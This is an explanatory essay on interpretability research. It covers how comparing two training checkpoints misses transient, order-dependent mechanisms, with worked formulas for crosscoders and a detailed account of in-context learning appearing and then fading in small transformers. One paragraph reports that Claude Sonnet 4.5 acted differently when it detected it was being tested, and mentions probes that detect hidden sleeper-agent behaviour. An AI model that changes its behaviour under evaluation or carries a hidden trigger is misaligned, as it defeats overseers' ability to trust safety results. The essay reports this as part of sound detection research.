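# Transient and order-dependent mechanisms in neural network training, and what a comparison of two endpoints misses

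## Checkpoints, circuits and the practice of comparing two models

A language model gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers in many small steps. To learn how a stage of training changed a model, researchers usually compare a copy saved before that stage with one saved after it. Most often, they compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the chat assistant its developer made from it. These endpoint comparisons do not show what happened between the two copies.

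### What training changes

The numbers are the model's weights. Pythia 1B, a small research model used in many studies of training, has about a billion of them. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in pretraining it learns to predict the next one. In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) gives Pythia's batch size as 2.1 million tokens, so its 143,000 steps come to about 300 billion tokens. Batch sizes differ between models, so researchers often date an event in training by tokens as well as by steps.

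A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. Pythia's step-1,000 checkpoint, for example, is the model as it stood after training on about 2.1 billion tokens. Anyone can download it and run it like a finished model.

Pretraining is usually only the first stage. Many developers add mid-training, on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text, and then post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training comes next, often using direct preference optimization (DPO), which Laubrock (2026) describes in *Represented but misread* as learning to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) may follow, with rewards for outputs such as maths answers that a program can check.

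### Inside the model

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that compute a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position in the prompt. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training. The residual stream at a position is the sum of the vector the model starts with for that token and the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". For the model to continue with "are" and not "is", the residual stream at "cabinet" has to carry the information that the subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular.

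Attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give to earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the residual stream. It has no access to later positions. In the example, a head at "cabinet" could put most of its weight on "keys" and carry over the information that "keys" is plural. Pythia 1B has 128 heads, eight in each of 16 layers (Xu, 2026, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*). Not all of them have a role this easy to interpret. Many heads in trained models put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern known as an attention sink.

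Induction heads matter more to the study of training than any other type of head. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a news story introduces Anna Kowalski and later mentions "Anna" again, an induction head raises the score of "Kowalski". It doesn't rely on stored information about either name, so the behaviour is easy to test with meaningless sequences. Xu generated 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair, A then B, appears amid filler and A returns at the end. The correct next token is B, which the model can't predict from memorised facts.

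Attention patterns alone do not prove that a head matters. The usual causal test is ablation, which means switching off a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. Xu sets the contribution of the suspected induction heads to zero, runs the nonsense sequences again and counts how often B is still the top prediction. The control is to switch off the same number of other heads, picked at random from the same layers, because switching off almost any heads may make a model worse.

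A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for a recognisable property of the input. For example, one direction might stand for "plural subject", and the further the residual stream at "cabinet" points along it, the higher the model scores "are" relative to "is". Researchers can't list these directions by hand in a large model, so they fit a sparse dictionary, a long list of learned directions that can rebuild each activation from only a few entries at a time. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary fitted to several models or checkpoints at once, so that entry 500 in one checkpoint can be matched with entry 500 in the next.

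A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. A standard example is completing the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Tigges and colleagues measure performance by the gap between the scores of the two names. They estimate how much each connection in the model contributes to that gap, then search for the smallest set of connections that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. To check the circuit, they replace the normal activations in every connection outside it with activations from a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right ending. If the model still outputs "Mary", the circuit is enough for the task. The circuit often contains less than 5% of the model's connections. It includes name-mover heads, which attend to the correct name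 and copy it.

A mechanism is any internal computation a model uses to produce a behaviour, including the many that nobody has yet reduced to a circuit.

### Why two checkpoints are the usual material

Researchers have studied the effects of post-training mainly by comparing base and post-trained models, as Laubrock observes. The most obvious reason is that developers of popular open-weight models typically release little besides the finished weights of a base model and an "instruct" or chat version of it. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more than 780 checkpoints to follow social bias over the course of training, but for Llama 3.2 (from Meta) and Qwen2.5 (from Alibaba) they had only the base and Instruct versions. Laubrock's study likewise uses a base and a final version of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3.

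Outsiders cannot fill the gap by repeating the training. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the pretraining documentation of 41 releases available by late August 2026. None of the 27 open-weight releases, which include Llama, Qwen and Gemma, met the audit's criteria for access to training code or for replicable data, while all 14 fully open releases met both. Releases are not generally becoming more open either. In 24 comparisons of a release with its predecessor, the disclosure score fell in 11 and rose in six.

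Checkpoints from outside groups offer a partial workaround. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, applied its own post-training recipe, Tülu 3, to the Llama 3.1 base model and published the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and at the end. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses that series and Zephyr, a similar project built on a base model from the French company Mistral. *Coopshift* (2026) assembles seven such lineages, each with a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint. Because the intermediate checkpoints come from outsiders' recipes, they are not evidence of how Meta made its own Llama assistant.

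Researchers sometimes leave out checkpoints even when they are available. Tigges and colleagues had access to every checkpoint of the two largest Pythia models but left them out of the circuit search because of the computation required. Very early checkpoints are also hard to measure. Yahia and colleagues found that they often fail to produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Xu had to run early Pythia checkpoints at higher numerical precision because some attention values were too small for the usual number format. For some purposes, the endpoints are the right things to compare. A company deciding whether to deploy a tuned model needs to know how it differs from the base model, but may not need to know how the difference arose.

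### What the open suites release

A few developers publish intermediate checkpoints. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia in 2023 with 154 checkpoints per model. Eleven come from the first 0.4% of training, at step 0 and at each power of two from 1 to 512, and the other 143 follow at intervals of 1,000 steps. No other suite in the table below has checkpoints from nearly as early in training.

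A release described as complete can still lack the checkpoints needed to study early learning. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 announced the release of "the entire model flow". Yet Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, could not see the start of grammar learning in Olmo 3, because Ai2 had released no checkpoints from that phase. In Pythia, grammar learning begins by about 100 million tokens. The first checkpoint that Hugging Face lists for its own small model, in *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints*, is at 94.4 billion tokens, which is under 1% of SmolLM3's training but would be almost a third of Pythia's.

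| Suite | Earliest checkpoints | What else the release holds | Inventory from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Step 0, then step 1 (about 2 million tokens) | 154 per model, up to 300 billion tokens; base models only | Tigges and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B (2024) | About 2 billion tokens | Pretraining up to about 3 trillion tokens | Xu |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | About 20 billion tokens | Pretraining up to about 5.1 trillion tokens | Xu |
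| OLMo 2 | For the 1B model, six before step 30,000, plus a separate early run with one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000 | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO and RL | Yahia and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 | None from the earliest phase | Later pretraining; SFT, DPO and final versions | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues; *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| SmolLM3 3B | 94.4 billion tokens | 118 from pretraining, 10 from long-context training, one per post-training step | *SmolLM3 3B checkpoints* |

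Newer suites have appeared, several of them in the last months of 2026. The closest successor to Pythia is Olmicro, which Ai2 released on November 30. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* explains that Pythia needed replacing because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and can process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Olmicro has five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with a total of 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them saved every 1,000 steps. Ai2 also ran post-training experiments on Olmicro but did not release the resulting models (Park, 2026, *Olmicro*).

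OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* also covers only a base model so far, though the European consortium has promised a post-trained version. The consortium saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens over a run of roughly 10 trillion. *SwaFlow* (2026) offers 386 checkpoints of a flow-based language model, which works on a different principle from the others.

Two of the newer releases extend into post-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model, describes a separate repository for each post-training stage, alongside major intermediate checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) promises checkpoints from every major stage, from pretraining through SFT and DPO to RL. Releases of this kind mostly provide one checkpoint at the end of each stage, which shortens the gaps between checkpoints but doesn't show what happens within a stage.

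Even a run with closely spaced checkpoints shows only one training history. The PolyPythias collection repeats Pythia's training with different random seeds, which let Yahia and colleagues follow ten versions of the 410-million-parameter model. They also used 25 models from the DataDecide collection, which varies the training data instead. Each has about a billion parameters and was trained on a different data recipe.

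But the pool of suitable models is small. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) looked for reasonably large models with closely spaced checkpoints and chose OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project. A study by He and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo 2. Much of what researchers know about the middle of language-model training therefore comes from a few fully open families, whose models are all far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

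### What two checkpoints can miss

An endpoint comparison may miss three things. The first is a transient mechanism, which forms, affects the model's behaviour for a while and is gone by the end of training. The second is the order in which the mechanisms present at the end formed. The third is path dependence, where a different training history would have left a different final mechanism.

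## What a two-model comparison measures and which histories it cannot tell apart

Researchers usually compare two checkpoints by subtracting one set of weights from the other, or by looking for features that both models have and features that only one has. Both methods measure the difference between two states, and many training histories can produce the same difference.

### Subtracting the weights

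Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a basic training step as

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \eta_t \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\theta^{t}$ is the list of weights at step $t$, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which the error on the current batch rises fastest, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move. Real language-model training calculates the step in a more elaborate way, but each step still adds some update $u_t$ to the weights. After $T$ steps,

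$$\theta^{T} - \theta^{0} = u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_{T-1}$$

Subtracting one endpoint's weights from the other's gives the exact total of the updates between them, but that total does not determine the separate updates. A weight that rises by 0.003 in the first half of training and falls by 0.003 in the second half has a net change of zero, the same as a weight that never moved.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. They also tracked updates during one RL run, which used a method called PRIME. About 72% of the weights were never updated, 20% ended up changed, and the other 8% received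 updates that cancelled out. So more than a quarter of the weights that were updated look unchanged in a before-and-after comparison.

The cancelled updates don't seem to have mattered much to the finished model. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the run and let only the 20% change, every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, and the model did slightly better on a maths test. That result doesn't show how the 8% affected the model during training, which could matter to someone studying the middle of the run. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the share of weights that change and later revert is highest in mid-training and then drops sharply, so a checkpoint from that period contains changes that the finished model lacks.

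Researchers also learn little about mechanisms from a list of changed weights, because a mechanism usually depends on many weights at once and the same weight can contribute to several mechanisms. They compare features to study mechanisms.

### Matching features with a crosscoder

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the crosscoder. One motive came from software engineering, where reviewers save time by reading only the lines that changed since the last version (the "diff"). A diff of two models could save safety reviewers time in the same way.

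To compare models A and B, a researcher runs the same text through both and records their activations at one layer, $a^A(x)$ and $a^B(x)$. An encoder combines the two into a single list of feature activations, $f_1(x), f_2(x)$ and so on, most of which are zero for any given token. Two separate decoders then try to rebuild the original activations from that list. Each feature $i$ therefore has one activation but two directions, $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B:

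$$\hat{a}^m(x) = b^m + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^m \qquad \text{for } m = A, B$$

where $b^m$ is a constant. Training the crosscoder means finding the encoder and decoders that make the following loss as small as possible, in the version that Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give for two models:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m} \lVert a^m(x) - \hat{a}^m(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big)\Big]$$

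The first term is the reconstruction error in both models. The second penalizes every active feature, and the penalty grows with the feature's activation and the lengths of its two directions. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the text.

The crosscoder's loss adds together the lengths of a feature's directions in the two models. Suppose a feature has length 1 in model A, and giving it length 0.1 in model B would slightly reduce the error there. The sum would rise from 1 to 1.1. If the loss instead used the length of a single vector made by joining the two directions, that length would rise from 1 to only about 1.005, so the crosscoder would nearly always keep the small second direction. Because the sum penalizes that direction more, the crosscoder sets it to zero unless it reduces the error enough, which produces features exclusive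 to one model.

To sort the features, researchers use the relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

If A is the earlier checkpoint and B the later one, a value near 0 means only the earlier model has the feature, so it was lost during training. A value near 1 means the feature is new, and a value near 0.5 means both models have it. Researchers choose the cut-offs. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses 0 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.9 to 1, with a slightly different formula that agrees at 0, 0.5 and 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call a feature exclusive only below 0.05 or above 0.95. A feature at 0.25 has no label under either scheme.

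Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. The researchers took the exclusive features as signs of what the model had learned or forgotten in fine-tuning, though they couldn't readily interpret most of them. A few thousand of the shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

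One known problem with the method is that it can label a feature "new" when the base model already had it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also warn that a difference in features may be more superficial than a difference in how the models process information. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) improves the sorting by dividing the dictionary before training into features for A only, features for B only and shared features. But even a perfect crosscoder for two models would contain no information about the checkpoints between them.

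### Eight histories, four results

If a feature is either present or absent at each of three checkpoints, it has eight possible histories. A researcher who sees only the first and last checkpoints can distinguish at most four of them.

| Start | Middle | End | History | Result from the two endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | Never there | Nothing to report |
| Absent | Present | Absent | Formed, then vanished | Nothing to report |
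| Absent | Absent | Present | Formed late | New |
| Absent | Present | Present | Formed early and stayed | New |
| Present | Absent | Absent | Lost early | Lost |
| Present | Present | Absent | Lost late | Lost |
| Present | Absent | Present | Vanished, then returned | Shared |
| Present | Present | Present | There throughout | Shared |

For new and lost features, comparing the endpoints gives the right overall change but not when it happened. The other two results are more misleading. A "shared" feature may have disappeared during training and formed again. A feature that existed only in the middle of training doesn't appear in a two-model crosscoder at all, because neither model's activations contain it.

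Both hidden patterns occur in real models, at least in how much a feature matters to a task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) divided each feature's effect on grammar tasks among three Pythia 1B checkpoints. One feature had shares of 0, 1 and 0, and another had 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46.

With $k$ intermediate checkpoints there are $2^{k+2}$ possible histories but only four endpoint results, so each result is consistent with $2^k$ histories. For $k = 10$, that is 1,024 histories, and only one of those consistent with "shared" has the feature present at every checkpoint.

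These histories aren't equally likely. A feature that turned on and off ten times would be strange. If researchers could assume that a feature changes state at most once, the endpoints would be much more informative, because "shared" could only mean present throughout and "nothing to report" could only mean never present. Only the dates when new features appeared and lost features disappeared would still be unknown. Inferring survival from two endpoints relies on this assumption, which usually goes unstated. Transient mechanisms violate it because they appear and then disappear.

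### Net change and total change

Features also vary in strength. In an invented example, a feature has strengths of 0, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 at five checkpoints. Its net change is the last value minus the first, which is 0. Its total change is the sum of the sizes of all increases and decreases, or 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. An endpoint comparison gives only the net change.

Dividing the size of the net change by the total change gives a measure that can be called directness:

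$$\text{directness} = \frac{|s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}}|}{\sum_j |s_{j+1} - s_j|}$$

where $s_j$ is the strength at checkpoint $j$. The invented feature has a directness of 0. A feature that climbs from 0 to 0.9 without ever falling back has a directness of 1, and one that goes 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 has a directness of a third. For a feature that never changes, the measure is undefined.

Directness depends on which checkpoints are used to compute it. With only two, it is always 1 unless the feature ends exactly where it began. An extra checkpoint can raise the total change but never lower it, so directness tends to fall as checkpoints are added. Measurement noise also lowers directness. If noise alone makes readings at neighbouring checkpoints differ by 0.02, the 153 gaps in a Pythia run add up to a total change of about 3, even for a feature that never changed. The directness of two features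 is therefore comparable only when they are measured at the same checkpoints and with similar noise.

No study cited here reports directness for individual weights, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured something related in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the course of RL with rewards that a program can verify (RLVR), and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line accounts for. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, while in SFT on the same base model the values centred on about 0.4. The RL result held across 13 setups, with models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

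The proposed explanation is that the reward for a correct final answer credits every token equally, including tokens that were mistakes. Most of the resulting updates are noise and average out, leaving a steady push towards patterns common to many successful answers.

This supports endpoint comparisons of such runs, because a weight that made a large move and then reversed it would fit a straight line badly, so large reversals can't be typical. The lower figure for SFT is harder to interpret, because a weight that rises quickly and then levels off also fits a line badly, even though it never turns back and has a directness of 1. An R² of 0.4 therefore shows that the path wasn't straight, but not whether it reversed.

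These paths are straight only to a degree. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), a line fitted to the first 75 steps of an RL run and extended to step 500 drifted well away from the real path. The directional match between the predicted and actual weight changes, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and the predicted change ended up 2.7 times too large. The endpoints alone could not have shown how straight these paths are. As Wang and colleagues note, one step may reinforce a pattern that later steps suppress, and a comparison of start and finish can't show whether the updates cancelled or accumulated.

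### Checkpoints are samples too

Saving intermediate checkpoints narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, because each gap between neighbouring checkpoints is a small endpoint comparison of its own.

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every $D$ steps, and a mechanism lasts for $L$ steps, where $L$ is less than $D$. A checkpoint catches the mechanism only if it forms less than $L$ steps before the next save. If it's equally likely to form at any moment between two saves, the chance of catching it is

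$$P = \frac{L}{D}$$

Pythia's checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, so a mechanism that lasts 300 steps has a 30% chance of being present at one of them. Prelude 9B's checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart, so a mechanism that lasts 2 billion tokens has about a 10% chance. A mechanism is certain to be present at one or more checkpoints if its lifetime $L$ is at least the spacing $D$. But a single high reading may be noise, and a mechanism must last at least $2D$ to be certain of appearing at two checkpoints.

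When checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the chance of catching a short-lived feature differs from gap to gap. The crosscoder that Bayazit and colleagues trained on Pythia 1B used checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature that formed at a random point in the last gap and lasted for 10 billion tokens would have had about a 3.5% chance of being present at the final checkpoint. The researchers chose the checkpoints by looking for points where grammar accuracy or the overall pattern of activations shifted, and accuracy was stable after 4 billion tokens. But they could still have missed a feature that formed and vanished without affecting either measure much.

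The formula also assumes that mechanisms form at random moments, but many important ones form early. Barez and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Olsson and others in which induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If Pythia followed the same schedule, only one of its checkpoints, at step 2,000, would fall inside that window. The earliest OLMoE and SmolLM3 checkpoints come far too late to show the heads forming on that schedule, so for studying early learning, a few well-placed checkpoints are more useful than hundreds of later ones.

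### Claims about state and claims about history

How much the missing history matters depends on what a researcher is claiming. "This head in the final model copies the correct name" is a claim about the model's state at one checkpoint. The model's response to a prompt depends on its present weights and the prompt (and on chance, if the output is sampled). An earlier checkpoint therefore cannot falsify the claim, even if a different head did the copying halfway through training. "The chat model has a refusal feature that the base model lacks" is a claim about two states, and two checkpoints are enough to test it.

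Claims about origin, persistence and cause are claims about training history. Claiming that a feature first formed during preference training, that a circuit survived fine-tuning, or that one mechanism made another possible requires evidence from training between the two models. These claims are easy to confuse with claims about the two models alone because the same words can express both. "Fine-tuning preserved the circuit" may mean only that both models have the circuit, or that it was present throughout fine-tuning.

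The best-known criticism of work on finished models is Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Saphra uses the title phrase for methods that examine only a model's final state. Her opening example is the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once believed that the host bird was being generous, and only the evolutionary history shows that it is being tricked. A structure in a neural network may likewise be a side effect of training, or a leftover that has lost its function, like the human tailbone. A researcher who sees only the finished model can easily invent a purpose for it.

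In a case from Saphra's own research, she and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised in different ways. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in a different region of weight space, but one cluster might simply have contained slower runs that would join the other later. They couldn't tell these two histories apart from the finished models, but they could from intermediate checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others did move to the better cluster.

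Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research in general in *Position* (2026). They distinguish why a model gave a certain output from why it developed the behaviour at all, and they want far more work on the second question. An answer to the first applies to one set of weights, whereas an account of the training process could apply to any model that process produces. They aim to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene if a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably gives the desired result.

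Their most useful example for this question is selective neurons, which respond to one class of output, such as pictures of one kind of object. A 2021 study found that these neurons, which had looked like a promising way to interpret networks, harm performance rather than doing the useful work people had assumed. This is a finding about the network's state. A 2023 study explained why the neurons were there by showing that they were left over from early training.

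Biderman and colleagues offer another, less convincing sign that the training path holds information that endpoint comparisons miss. Earlier work had found that a model's partly trained checkpoints predict which text it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. This shows that intermediate checkpoints are valuable during a run, but once the final model exists, a researcher can test directly what it has memorised.

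Earlier checkpoints can still help with claims about state, by showing when the evidence for them is weak. The clearest case is step 0, before the model has learned anything. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which sparse dictionaries, and maps of which parts of an input matter most, gave plausible-looking interpretations of networks with random weights. If a method finds meaningful-looking features at step 0, finding similar ones in the trained model is only weak evidence for a claim about that model. The claim may still be true, but it needs better support.

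Other researchers think that analysing the finished model is enough for many purposes. Barez and colleagues describe this "pragmatic" approach fairly, although three of them, including Saphra, also signed the position paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved differently when a prompt contained signs that it was a test, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Researchers found a direction in the activations that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and used it to examine how the model behaved without that awareness. They didn't need to know when the awareness had formed. Similarly, a probe that almost perfectly separates prompts that trigger a hidden "sleeper agent" behaviour from ordinary prompts is useful even if nobody knows when the behaviour formed.

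Biderman and colleagues accept that repairs made after training are often necessary, but they want research on training to supplement them, because such repairs often fail in new conditions and give no guidance on how to avoid the problem next time. This is a fair objection to relying on repairs alone, but it doesn't make the findings about the finished model less true. Saphra concedes in her essay that some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property, can be made without observing training. She later told Quanta Magazine (2025) that without knowing a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". That goes further than her essay, and too far if it covers every sense of "why", since a circuit can explain why a model outputs "Mary" rather than "John" without explaining why the circuit exists.

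The essay's practical advice is sounder. Saphra recommends repeating any analysis of a final model on several intermediate checkpoints, and says this takes very little extra effort. That's true of a simple probe, but not of a circuit search that needs a lot of compute, as the Pythia study that skipped its two largest models illustrates. A finding about a model's state also needs another test if the developer continues training, because it holds only for the checkpoint tested.

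Even a complete set of checkpoints can't establish causes on its own, because, as Saphra acknowledges, causal claims require interventions. For example, switching off an induction head in a finished model shows that the model currently depends on it, but not that in-context learning arose because induction heads formed. A series of checkpoints in which the two appear together doesn't show this either, since a third change could have produced both. As Barez and colleagues recount, Olsson's team tested this by changing how the heads form. An induction head normally relies on a head in an earlier layer for information about the previous token. The team built that step into the attention calculation, so that a single layer was enough. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training.

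## Strategies that appear and then disappear in small transformers

Olsson's team studied how transformers develop in-context learning (ICL), the ability to use information in the prompt to solve a task without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that ICL can also fade. Researchers had generally assumed that once a model acquired ICL, it would keep it as long as the training loss kept falling. Singh, Chan and colleagues used an artificial task with two known solutions, so they could test for each one throughout training.

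### In-context learning that fades

The task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A prompt contains eight drawings, each followed by a label, and then a query drawing for the model to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the query, so the model can find one of them and copy its label, which is ICL. Each character also has the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise each character's label, which Singh and colleagues call in-weights learning (IWL). Both solutions give the right answer on every training prompt, so training accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

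To measure ICL, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1, chosen at random for each prompt, which made memorised labels useless. In 12-layer transformers, accuracy on this test rose above the 50% expected from guessing, peaked and then declined, all while the training loss kept falling. A 2022 study by Chan and others had used the same settings but stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Anyone comparing the untrained model with that endpoint would have concluded that training produces ICL, but would have found no ICL if the endpoint had been late enough.

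ICL faded at every depth the researchers tried. It faded more slowly when there were more characters to learn and when the model had a wider residual stream, which suggested that the two solutions were competing for space. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to stop the fading within the training time tested. These results did not explain why ICL formed at all if training would eventually replace it.

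### The strategy that replaces it

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, answered that question with a much smaller model. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, without the blocks of neurons that normally follow the heads. The researchers rotated and flipped the Omniglot characters to make more classes and trained the model on 12,800 classes. Each prompt has two labelled drawings and a query, and one of the drawings always shows the same character as the query.

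Suppose character X has label 24 throughout training and character Y has label 25. Four tests with X as the query distinguish the possible strategies.

| Test | What the prompt contains | Score with ICL only | Score with CIWL only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | A drawing of X, but with 0 and 1 as the labels | 100% | 50% |
| IWL | No drawing of X and no label 24 | Chance | Chance |
| CIWL | Label 24, but next to a different character | 50% | 100% |
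| Flip | X with label 25 and Y with label 24; the answer 25 counts as correct | 100% | 0% |

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is an unexpected hybrid strategy. A model using it has memorised that X goes with 24, but can give that answer only if 24 appears in the prompt. The finished model scored 98.7% on the CIWL test. On the IWL test, where it had to choose among all 12,800 labels, it scored only 0.08%, compared with the 0.008% expected by chance.

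Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The Flip score peaked early in that period, when ICL dominated, then fell below 50% and ended at 0.

### What changes inside the two layers

ICL relies on an induction circuit, made up of a previous-token head in layer 1 and an induction head in layer 2 that depends on it. Here the token before each label is a drawing, so the layer-2 head can match the query with a drawing and copy that drawing's label.

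As CIWL takes over, the layer-1 heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to the label itself. The layer-2 heads match and copy much as before. Singh and colleagues think that layer 1 learns to turn label 24 into something like a typical drawing of X. Layer 2 would still compare the query with a character, but one stored in the weights instead of shown in the prompt. They found this hard to verify directly.

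They found stronger evidence for where the change happens by swapping layers between checkpoints of the same run. In one test, they replaced each checkpoint's layer 2 and output matrix with the versions from the end of training. For checkpoints after the early stage in which layer 2 forms, these hybrid models reproduced the original scores, including the rise and fall of ICL. So a layer 2 from a model that no longer used ICL could still perform ICL when combined with an earlier layer 1.

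In the reverse test, the researchers held layer 1 and the input embeddings at one checkpoint and took the rest of the model from later ones. The scores stayed almost flat. Together, the swaps show that changes in layer 1 produced the switch. The weights of layer 2 may also have kept changing, but any later changes made little difference to these tests.

Comparing only the untrained and finished models would show that training taught the model CIWL, which correctly describes the final state. It would not reveal ICL, because ICL is at chance in both models. The layer-2 heads would look like simple label copiers, with no sign that they had once been part of an induction circuit.

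A one-layer model can learn CIWL, so a careful researcher might have found it suspicious that the finished two-layer model depends heavily on both layers. Accuracy on the CIWL test fell from 98.7% to 57.5% when layer 1's contribution to the information that layer 2 uses for matching was removed. This dependence looks like a leftover from ICL, like the tailbone in Saphra's analogy, but a researcher couldn't confirm that from the finished model alone.

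### Changing the order of learning

To find out how each strategy affects the other, Singh and colleagues changed which one the model could learn first. They began by training a new model on prompts that only ICL can solve, because the labels change from one prompt to the next. The model got stuck on a long plateau, although ICL had formed quickly on the standard data. When they gave it a frozen layer 2 and output matrix from the end of the standard run, it learned ICL fast. ICL therefore forms more easily when the model can also learn CIWL, because learning CIWL helps to build the layer 2 that both need.

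The borrowed layer 2 came from a model that had used ICL earlier, so ICL might have shaped it. To rule this out, the researchers trained another model only on prompts that CIWL can solve and ICL can't. They froze layer 2 and the output matrix from various checkpoints of that run, then trained the rest of the model on the ICL-only prompts. ICL formed when the frozen weights came from checkpoints between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training, but not when they came from much earlier or later. By the later checkpoints, layer 2 had probably become too specialised for CIWL.

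This also weakens the leftover theory, because a layer 2 that can work with an induction-style layer 1 develops even in a run without ICL. The dependence between the layers in the standard model therefore need not come from ICL. The CIWL-only model never performed ICL, but for part of its training it contained half of a working ICL circuit. Comparing its first and last checkpoints would have missed this transient property, and so would testing for ICL at every checkpoint.

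In the next experiment, the researchers continued training whole checkpoints from the CIWL-only run on the standard data, which allows both strategies. Early checkpoints developed ICL for a while and then returned to CIWL. Later checkpoints, which had fully learned CIWL, never developed ICL, although a model trained on that data from scratch does.

But CIWL does not depend on ICL. When the researchers prevented layer-1 heads from attending to the previous token, ICL couldn't form, but CIWL developed on almost its usual schedule.

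A model can thus reach CIWL after a period of ICL, with ICL blocked, or by learning CIWL first. All three histories give the same result on the Flip test, so a researcher can't use the test to tell which one occurred. The finished circuits might still differ in detail, which would be path dependence.

### A toy model of cooperation and competition

Singh and colleagues borrow the word "coopetition" from game theory for rivals that also help each other. Their mathematical version has four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts to reduce this loss:

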